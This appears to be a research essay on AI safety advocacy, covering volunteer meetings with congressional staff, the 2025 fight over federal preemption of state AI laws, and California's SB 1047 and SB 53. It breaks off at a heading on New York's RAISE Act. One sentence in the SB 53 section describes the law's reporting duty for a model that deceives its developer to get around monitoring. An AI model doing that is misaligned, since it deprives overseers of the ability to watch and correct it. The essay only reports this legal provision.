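Almost all first-hand accounts of AI safety meetings come from advocates. People whose meetings led nowhere are less likely to write about them, and the advocates who do write often want to recruit others or raise money. Staff are also polite to nearly everyone. Green-Lowe wrote that even the most unwelcome groups can often get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, because refusing would cause more trouble than agreeing.

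The participant from MIRI in PauseAI US's April 2026 lobby day made the same point about politeness. This volunteer went to five offices in two days:

- At the office of Representative Robert Menendez of New Jersey, a constituent led the meeting with staff.
- At Senator Cory Booker's, nobody was free, so the group took contact details.
- At Senator Andy Kim's, several volunteers spoke to one staffer.
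- At Representative Donald Norcross's, two staffers met the participant alone.
- At Representative Veronica Escobar's, the participant and De Simone had an appointment with Escobar, who was delayed by a vote and came in only to say hello.

Staff asked how soon very powerful AI might arrive and whether PauseAI worked with AI companies. The participant thought the meetings had made progress but found the staff hard to read. Other volunteers from New Jersey left one meeting with a possible introduction to two more offices, but nobody had promised a vote.

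Staffers' actions after a meeting are better evidence of interest than their friendliness during it. After the 2023 meetings, some staffers sent Orpheus draft proposals or introduced colleagues, and a few arranged introductions to two members of Congress. Orpheus believed that most of the benefit came from this minority. About four staffers cared a lot about extinction risk and could also help with a bill, roughly one for every 12 to 18 meetings. This rate is one person's judgement, from a time when AI was new to Congress and staff were eager to learn. Orpheus was also working with a known organisation and put its name first in the email.

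By the same standard, CAIP's record is stronger. It counted 406 congressional meetings in under two years, and some offices invited it to propose AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills. It submitted 15 proposals. Inviting proposals takes an office some effort, so it shows more interest than a polite half-hour meeting does. But CAIP had up to ten full-time employees, so its record is little evidence of what people could achieve in their spare time.

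### Objections to amateur advocates

Some people who work on AI policy fear that inexperienced advocates will make the subject look foolish. Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 specialists before going to Washington, and one prominent figure advised against the trip. Orpheus thought such fears were reasonable but that the field was too hostile to newcomers. Neither side had a documented case of a clumsy meeting that reduced support for a bill. Such a case would be hard to spot, since an unimpressed assistant would probably stop replying.

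#### Vague requests

A request for "action on AI" gives an assistant nothing specific to take to the member. Training can mostly solve this. PauseAI US gave its April volunteers a workshop, a script and a named bill as a fallback. The office may still be unable to act on a precise request, as when volunteers ask a House member for a treaty. Volunteers are less likely to waste the meeting if they first ask a policy specialist what the member's committees are working on.

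#### Technical errors

Volunteers will sometimes get facts about AI wrong. Hall and Deardorff note that a reputation for misleading legislators can ruin a lobbyist, and even an honest mistake may make an assistant less willing to rely on a volunteer. Volunteers can reduce this risk by dividing the work. In Escobar's office, the MIRI participant explained the technology and De Simone discussed policy. In another meeting, an engineer covered the technology, so the MIRI participant could concentrate on policy. The Pittsburgh founder, who has no technical background, gave the office a model treaty and said experts would have to work out the details.

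Saying "I don't know, but I can find out" also gives a volunteer a reason to write to the office again. This works only if a specialist answers the volunteer's question promptly, so groups that train many volunteers need specialists available to help.

#### Talk of extinction

Orpheus and De Simone both found offices more receptive to warnings about human extinction than people might expect, though such warnings may make a volunteer seem unserious. Orpheus expected ridicule in 2023, but some staff said they were worried too, although few planned to do anything about it. Orpheus had put little emphasis on loss of control over AI and later wished to have said more about it. De Simone found that many offices had never heard the argument before.

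CAIP found it harder to discuss remedies with offices than to discuss risks. When its staff proposed a ban or pause on superintelligence research, they usually got blank stares and the meeting soon ended. When they proposed mandatory audits, offices invited them back to meet more senior staff. So a volunteer may be able to speak frankly about extinction and still do better to ask for testing than for a ban or pause. However, CAIP's experience dates from before the summer of 2025. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause frontier development, and a senator's public request is harder to dismiss as a fringe idea.

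Preparation helps volunteers handle hostile questions. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told the April conference about a staffer who asked, "are you the idiots who want China to win?" Leahy answered that it would be foolish for only one country to pause and that the United States should negotiate, as it did in the Cold War. The staffer reportedly became more interested. A volunteer without a ready answer might have lost the staffer's attention.

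ControlAI's paid advocates in Britain also began without contacts. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 of them with parliamentarians in person. Staff and MPs had warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", yet more than 100 parliamentarians have supported it. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues. Newcomers can evidently build contacts from nothing, but few people with another job could manage the campaign's pace of about two briefings a week. Signing a statement also commits a legislator to much less than voting for a law.

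American legislators use alarming language about AI themselves. At a House subcommittee session, Rep. Dave Min feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects, according to his office's account. Rep. Maxwell Frost imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire". Neither remark mentioned extinction, so they show only that strong warnings about AI are acceptable in Congress.

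#### No follow-up

A volunteer who visits once and doesn't follow up probably achieves little, because assistants see so many other proposals. PauseAI US told its April volunteers to treat their meetings as a beginning. One local organiser described contacting a representative's office for weeks until it agreed to support the group. CAIP's staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. Four half-hour meetings a year would total two hours, twice the time Green-Lowe estimates for a single proposal.

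Paid advocates can keep up such a schedule more easily, but only while they have funding. CAIP ceased most operations in 2025 for lack of funds, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Policy*, and anyone who had relied on its staff for advice had to find someone else. A local volunteer group costs little to run, so it can continue after losing a donor, but it may not last without its founder.

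CAIP had also begun to combine specialists with volunteers. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* describes how the group brought teams from 14 universities to a House office building in February 2025 to demonstrate the dangers of current AI systems. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, stayed for half an hour, and many staffers tried the demonstrations. The students could show the technology working, and CAIP had a bill ready for anyone who asked how to respond. CAIP was planning to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn when it ran short of money.

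## Did citizens defeat the industry over federal preemption of state AI laws?

Citizens were on the winning side on 1 July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. But AI safety volunteers were at most a small part of a coalition that included 17 Republican governors. The senator who mattered most, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, had opposed the ban before she agreed to a compromise. By late November 2026 Congress had not passed such a ban, though the industry had gained some of what it wanted through the Trump administration and in Colorado.

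### How the ban got into the budget bill

The idea came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. In May 2024 he proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI rules, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. That December a bipartisan House task force suggested combining federal preemption with a strong federal standard. Its Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, said a few months later that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

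In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI policy should be. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked it to override state AI laws in some form. OpenAI wanted to replace them with a purely voluntary national framework. The trade association TechNet suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption.

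The House Energy and Commerce Committee went further than most of these requests. It added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to the budget bill, with no federal rules to replace state ones. The House passed the bill in May by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, later admitted that she had voted for it without knowing about the ban, and said she would vote against the bill if it came back with the ban.

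The bill used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Under the Byrd Rule, every provision must affect the budget, and the Senate's parliamentarian judges whether it does. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition for federal money. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new funds from BEAD, a broadband programme, would have to stop regulating AI. Many insiders expected the parliamentarian to reject this, but she accepted it.

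The link to broadband also gave opponents a new argument, that states which regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42.5 billion programme. According to Axios, this brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian. She reopened her decision, and the revised text put a state's older funding at risk only if it took some of the new money. Poor rural states would still have found the offer hardest to refuse. Montana's total broadband grant was worth 22 per cent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 per cent for New York's. The ban would therefore have put more pressure on Montana than on California and New York, the states whose regulation its supporters often complained about.

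The ban was the top priority for big technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, said it was spending a seven-figure sum on advertisements for the ban. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicly supported the ban.

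The industry was not united, however. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in a newspaper article. One technology lobbyist who opposed the moratorium told Obsolete that it was a "fluke" that came mainly from Andreessen Horowitz. The lobbyist believed the largest companies all wanted it but worried that asking for it would look greedy.

### The case for one national rule

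A company that offers the same AI system everywhere has to follow every state's rules at once. A supporter of the ban pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Lawyers who can work through them cost a startup proportionally more than they cost Google. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* includes a statement from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, warning that a patchwork of laws would "crush startups". Supporters also argued that AI crosses state borders, that Congress has the power to regulate interstate commerce, and that 50 sets of rules would help China catch up. Congress had already overridden state laws by setting uniform rules for food labels in 1990 and for trucking in 1994.

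Obsolete replies that state AI laws differ but rarely contradict each other, so a company can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. This answers the claim that compliance is impossible, but it also means that one strict state could in effect regulate the whole country, which many of the ban's supporters objected to.

The trucking and food laws are a better reply, because each replaced state rules with a federal standard. The moratorium offered no replacement, and Congress had passed no significant new technology rules in decades. Even some of the moratorium's opponents wanted a national law. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told the Associated Press that she favoured limited federal legislation that left states free to protect their residents (AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025)). Much of the dispute was therefore about what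 would replace the state laws.

### A compromise that lasted one day

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats. If every Democrat voted to remove the ban, the amendment would need four Republican votes to pass. On Thursday 26 June, reports emerged that Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky had signed a letter asking the majority leader, John Thune, to take the ban out of the bill.

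On Sunday Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Blackburn is the main champion of a federal Kids Online Safety Act, and her state includes Nashville and its music industry. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she also hoped the deal would get Cruz to advance her bill.

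Axios (2025) reported that states would have to show that an exempted law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could therefore challenge a child safety law in court as too burdensome. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published an analysis that night warning that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Americans for Responsible Innovation said that even Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, was at risk. Its statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. An open letter from 140 mostly left-leaning groups made a similar argument.

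According to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Mike Davis, who runs the conservative Article III Project, phoned Steve Bannon at eight on Monday morning. Bannon is a former Trump aide whose *War Room* programme urges its audience to pressure Republicans. Davis asked for the first hour of the show and used it to attack the ban. Bannon then called Blackburn and, by his own account, promised her his audience's support if she dropped the compromise.

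Blackburn announced at eight that evening that she was backing out. An hour later she filed an amendment to delete the ban, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as a cosponsor. With Hawley and Paul also in favor, the vote was likely to be a 50–50 tie, which would have kept the ban in the bill unless the vice president voted to remove it. Then Susan Collins of Maine signed on, which probably decided the outcome. At one in the morning, supporters of the ban still hoped that Trump would speak up for it, but he made no statement. The Senate voted at about four.

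### What changed Blackburn's position?

In her statement on Monday evening, Blackburn said the ban "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". LawAI had said the compromise would fail to protect the first two groups. Davis and Bannon had also talked about children and artists, and the reference to conservatives sounds more like them, so her words fit either explanation.

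Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the party's reversal was entirely due to Bannon and Davis. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that had itself lobbied against the ban, in effect told Nguyen the same. His view carries some weight because he might have been expected to claim the credit for his own side. Blackburn's office later disputed that Bannon had persuaded her, but this is weak evidence because few senators would want to be seen taking instructions from a podcast host.

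Transformer gives more weight to the legal analysis, which advocacy groups passed on to Senate leaders on Monday. Blackburn had accepted the deal because she thought it protected children and artists, and she withdrew when it became clear that it didn't. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, since the analysis came out on Sunday night and Bannon's call was on Monday morning. Davis may have used the analysis when he told Bannon that the compromise was worse than the original.

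LawAI's analysis and Bannon's support probably both mattered. The analysis gave Blackburn a reason to leave the deal, and Bannon offered her protection from other Republicans' anger. Neither had to change what she wanted, because she had asked Thune to remove the ban only days earlier. LawAI's role fits the theory of legislative subsidy, in which specialists help legislators do what they already want. Persuading Cruz would have been much harder.

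*Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that Blackburn also said on the Senate floor that she and Cruz had been unable to find a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators, attorneys general and members of the House who had objected. A senator has good reason to credit elected officials in public, so her statement doesn't prove that they influenced her. Still, it is the most direct evidence of any group's influence, because it comes from Blackburn herself.

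#### How many people called?

Davis said that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their home-state senators. If all the contacts went to Republicans, each Republican senator would have received about 170 on average. Members of Congress receive an average of about 400 messages a day, and senators probably get more. So the campaign was noticeable, especially if most contacts were phone calls, but not overwhelming. Davis did not say how many of the 3,000 people lived in Tennessee.

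These callers were unpaid citizens, and in that sense Bannon's account supports the idea that citizens can influence Congress. But they had advantages that most AI safety volunteers lack. They were responding to a man who could get a senator on the phone, and many were presumably Republican voters contacting Republicans, the only senators whose votes were in doubt. The PauseAI US participant who found only Democrats on the list of representatives to visit in April 2026 would have had little influence on those senators.

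### What the other opponents contributed

#### State officials

Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, formerly Trump's press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote that they supported the budget bill but not a ban that took away states' powers. Forty attorneys general also opposed the ban, as did legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy. Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz’s AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* puts the number of legislators at 260.

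Apart from Blackburn's remark, little connects these officials to a particular senator's vote. Paxton wrote to both of Texas's senators, but one of them, Cruz, defended the ban until it was lost. The officials were also not ordinary citizens, since they were defending their own power to make and enforce laws. A Republican senator could side with them and claim to be defending states' rights, which was easier than siding with a left-leaning advocacy group.

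#### Child safety groups, unions and churches

Child safety groups probably influenced the terms of the dispute more than they influenced any single vote. Blackburn insisted on an exemption for laws protecting children, and the compromise collapsed partly because groups such as Common Sense Media told senators that the exemption was inadequate. But the groups already had an ally in Blackburn, who had worked on children's safety for years.

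There is less evidence that unions and churches made a difference. Teamsters president Sean O'Brien called the moratorium "a disaster for communities and working people", The Dallas Express reported. Unions could help keep Democrats together, but most Democrats opposed the moratorium anyway. Public Citizen lists evangelical and other religious organisations among the opponents but does not name a senator they persuaded. A group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025, but they asked for AI development to accelerate "responsibly", Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

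#### Professional AI safety groups and volunteers

Professional safety groups have a better claim than citizens to credit for defeating preemption. LawAI found the weakness in the compromise, while Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation helped build the coalition and circulate the analysis. Transformer suggested that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them.

Yet Transformer calls the result a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, and says a ban covering only state laws on extreme risks would probably have passed. That claim can't be tested directly, but Blackburn's compromise gives it some support. She asked for exemptions for children and artists but was ready to suspend state laws against catastrophic AI risks for five years.

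Fear of powerful AI did come up in the debate. Greene said that she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the machine intelligence that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, though she also objected that the ban violated states' rights. She was a member of the House, which had passed the budget bill by a single vote, so her threat to oppose it was serious.

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, asked its supporters to contact their senators about the ban. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) and the accounts by Nguyen and the Associated Press do not mention visits by AI safety volunteers. That is weak evidence that such visits made no difference, because reporters seldom hear about a constituent's meeting with a legislative assistant. Only Tennesseans could have approached Blackburn as constituents, but a visit to another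 Republican's office might have made that senator more willing to abandon the ban. However, nobody has documented a visit that changed a senator's position.

### Did public pressure beat money?

The 99 to 1 vote makes the victory look larger than it was. Opponents of the ban needed four Republican votes and got 52. That Monday, most of the other 48 Republicans had shown no public sign of opposing the ban. Once the outcome was clear and Trump had stayed silent, they gained nothing by going on record in favour of an unpopular measure. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban, saying that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". A source told Perrigo and Chow that Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep it, may have done so by mistake.

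Opponents had worried that if they won narrowly, Thune would put the ban back in a final package of amendments. The size of the vote made that difficult, since almost every Republican had voted against the ban.

The opponents were also defending existing law, which is usually a large advantage. It was a smaller one here because the ban was already in a bill that Republicans were determined to pass by 4 July, and removing it required a majority for an amendment. But this was still easier than passing a new law, because 47 votes were almost certain and a few Republicans had disliked the ban from the beginning.

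On Monday morning, after Blackburn's compromise, the ban appeared to have enough votes. By evening, one senator had withdrawn from the deal, leaving the count tied. A campaign that moves one or two votes can defeat an industry when the margin is this narrow, but not when the majority is ten votes larger.

The opponents of preemption included unions, national think tanks, professional advocacy groups and some technology companies, as well as citizens. The industry's supporters were richer, but nobody knows how much they spent on this provision. The industry lost on a matter it cared about, even with support from the White House and party leaders, but public pressure might not have been enough without the governors, the lawyers and the split among Republicans.

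### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn. By 19 November 2025 they were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add it to the annual defence bill. This time Trump endorsed preemption publicly.

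Mostly the same opponents came together, from Bannon to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reports that Scalise gave up in early December, conceding that the defence bill was not the "best place" for the measure. There was no vote on the measure, so it is even harder than in July to tell who persuaded whom.

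Trump's open support failed to save preemption five months after the July vote, which makes it less likely that his silence had decided that vote. But the comparison is imperfect because a defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans would have needed some Democratic votes, while the budget bill needed only a majority.

On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some BEAD broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The administration thus revived a version of the funding condition that the Senate had rejected less than six months earlier.

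An executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued that the president has no authority to eliminate such laws or ban states from passing them. The task force has to persuade a judge that a particular state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. But a state may weaken its law to avoid the cost and risk of a lawsuit, so the order could help companies even if the government never won a case.

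Companies in Colorado got relief from a state AI law without an act of Congress, possibly because of lawsuits. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced the act, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado had amended the law before, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the rewrite.

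In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, also asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group replied that the agency has no power to do this.

### What Congress considered in 2026

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Legislators have since proposed combining limits on state laws with new duties for AI companies, to give the public more in exchange for preemption.

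| Proposal | Limits on state laws | New federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Almost all AI regulation, for ten years | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | The same, with exemptions, for five years | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits of leading developers twice a year |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models |

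The June draft, from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have frozen only state laws on developing AI (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Unions and consumer advocates still rejected it, as did House Democrats within hours of its release (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) is the source for the terms of the September draft.

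The two defeats of 2025 probably helped produce these better offers. In December 2025, Transformer predicted that the industry would have to concede far more in a third attempt. But AI was also becoming less popular with voters, which would have made a blanket ban harder to pass even without an organised campaign.

Narrower proposals might leave the safety groups with fewer allies. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas central to AI safety advocates: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill would leave alone protections for minors, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, and laws that apply to every industry. A child safety group that fought the 2025 moratorium to save its own state's laws would therefore have less reason to fight this bill. The rejection of the June draft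 suggests that a broad coalition could still form against a three-year freeze, but that draft covered more than the FRONTIER Act.

On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum standard. Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people better. People who want strong state laws would then have much less reason to oppose preemption. Companies would also gain much less from it, because they could still face different and stricter rules in different states.

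According to Broadband Breakfast, none of the main attempts to override state AI laws had become a federal statute by 29 November 2026. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Hashim thinks the election has made strong AI legislation much more likely. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Congresswoman Trahan argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver it. Her proposal leaves open who would decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. If courts decide, companies could challenge state laws one by one. LawAI saw the same danger in the compromise that Blackburn abandoned.

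## What happened to state AI safety bills that the industry opposed?

The legislatures of California and New York passed three bills to regulate the most capable AI systems in 2024 and 2025, each by a wide margin and despite opposition from much of the industry. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the first, SB 1047. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law, but SB 53 lost its independent audit requirement before it was enacted, and the RAISE Act later lost its ban on releasing dangerous models. Supporters of these bills had to change the law, so they lacked the advantage of defending the status quo that opponents of federal preemption had in 2025.

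### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that back it and help shape it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security California Action.

Unpaid people may have helped start SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* describes how someone the writer knew, who hadn't realised that states had senators, explained AI risk to Wiener at another person's request. She later heard that he had taken it to heart. Wiener also went to gatherings in San Francisco where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed AI. This anecdote comes from the bill's supporters, and few legislators live near so many people who worry about AI.

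The first version covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. Their developers had to adopt safety protocols, undergo audits and give "reasonable assurance" that the models would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Maginative's *California’s AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments*. The bill also created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected in *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) that developers would have to "guarantee that their models would never result in certain harms". This would be a strong objection to a literal guarantee, because no developer can foresee everything users will do with a model. In August 2024 Wiener replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care", which courts already apply in negligence cases, and dropped the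 plan for a new agency. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then judged the bill good on balance. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported it, while Google, Meta and OpenAI remained opposed.

Opponents also argued that the cost of testing could cripple startups, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). They said the bill also endangered open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill did not create exorbitant costs for startups and that basic risk assessments were "the bare minimum". A company that can spend $100 million to train a model can probably afford to test it. But small firms that build on free models could still suffer if large developers stopped releasing them.

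#### What opponents spent

Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September 2024, its highest quarterly total there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). LAist reported that Google's filing listed more than 30 bills without dividing the money among them, so the amount spent on SB 1047 cannot be determined from it. Records examined by CalMatters (2024) show that Google's payments that summer funded two groups' advertising against bills that would have made technology platforms pay for journalism.

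The other filings are no more precise. KQED reported that the Chamber of Commerce spent slightly less than $1.2 million on more than 100 bills in the first quarter of 2024. That averages less than $12,000 per bill. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring. A better measure of the opposition's size is the number of companies and organisations that registered against SB 1047, which was 165.

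#### What volunteers did

In August, a post titled *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047* asked volunteers to call and email Buffy Wicks and Kate Sanchez, the leaders of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and urge them to advance the bill "without watering it down". The bill advanced, but with the August amendments. The post addressed Californians in general, so most callers probably did not live in either member's district.

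In September the volunteers turned to Newsom, who represents everyone in the state. *Join the SB 1047 coalition* offered no template and told them to name their town and write in their own words. This was good advice, given that congressional staff place little weight on identical messages. Organisers also offered to help people hold letter-writing events.

In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors reported more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September, or about 200 each working day, and more than 7,000 signatures on a petition. Californians also favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

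#### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Wiener replied that he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to change the bill.

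The veto message is a poor guide to what the industry wanted, since companies had complained that the bill might cover too many developers, not too few. Supporters of the bill suspected that donors had influenced Newsom. Astral Codex Ten points to the investor Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied against the bill. Conway had given $200,000 to the campaign to keep Newsom in office in 2021 and had helped organise technology companies to support it. That could explain why Newsom listened to him, but it doesn't establish why Newsom vetoed the bill, and the account relies on anonymous supporters.

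Investors seem to have expected the bill to have little effect on large technology companies. A prediction market had given it a one-in-three chance of becoming law, yet after the veto the shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 per cent on average, the same as the Nasdaq. Share prices can't show what the bill would have cost OpenAI or startups, because they weren't publicly traded.

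### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to follow it. The new bill mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Unlike SB 1047, it did not make them liable for harm their models caused.

In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill by adding annual independent audits from 2030 to check that companies followed their own protocols, and approved it without a dissenting vote. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that companies would define and publish these protocols, "and then they will have to follow them".

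SB 53 then went to the Appropriations Committee with 260 other bills. Twice a year, this committee decides in private which bills on its "suspense file" will go to the full Assembly. The committee passed a weaker version of SB 53 on 29 August, and dozens more edits followed on 5 September, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

The official analysis for the final committee hearing, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists changes made since July "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, legislators

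- removed the independent audits,
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million,
- raised the annual revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million,
- took whistleblower protection away from contractors,
- let developers keep risk assessments of models they use internally out of public view, with confidential summaries going to the state, and
- barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

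The new maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. One late change did strengthen the bill. After Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener why a catastrophe had to involve 100 deaths, the final text lowered the threshold to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

#### One clause, before and after

A small change in the definition of a reportable incident significantly weakened both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The change concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards through further training.

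| Law | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers report the theft of model weights or unauthorised changes to them (July 2025) | They report it only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (September 2025) |
| RAISE Act | Developers report theft that gives "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (June 2025) | The same condition as in California (March 2026) |

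Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that someone has copied its model weights, and the thief uses them in an attack that kills people in September. The July version of SB 53 gave the company 15 days to tell the state, so officials would have known by 16 March. Under the final version, the company does not have to report the theft until someone has been hurt. A legislator can still truthfully say that the bill requires incident reports, but this one would arrive too late to prevent the attack.

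The San Francisco Public Press slightly overstates the case by calling the result "post-disaster documentation". California's final text also requires a report, even if nobody has been hurt, when a model outside a test deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

#### Who asked for the changes?

Nobody in the Capitol has taken credit for most of the edits. Wiener's communications director said the changes came out of discussions that included the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to the trade association TechNet. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had wanted particular lines changed, his staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

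This section therefore relies on the industry's public arguments in place of its reasons on each clause. The Chamber of Commerce preferred no disclosure at all over requiring companies to publish safety plans and justify any redactions. OpenAI wanted the state to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks instead. The industry also complained more generally that regulation would stifle innovation, and Wiener replied that a disaster would bring a much harsher reaction. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, defended even a modest law because the information that companies had to publish could guide later laws.

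Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, according to California records examined by the San Francisco Public Press. On 8 September it became the first large AI company to endorse the bill. Google reported spending more than $3.5 million in 2025 on lobbying over "technology budget funding and generative artificial intelligence", according to Route Fifty (2026), but did not break the total down by bill.

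There is much less evidence of citizen activity for SB 53 than for SB 1047. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California’s AI bill* reports that a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Newsom in favour of the bill, but its sponsors published no comparable count of calls. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

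### The RAISE Act

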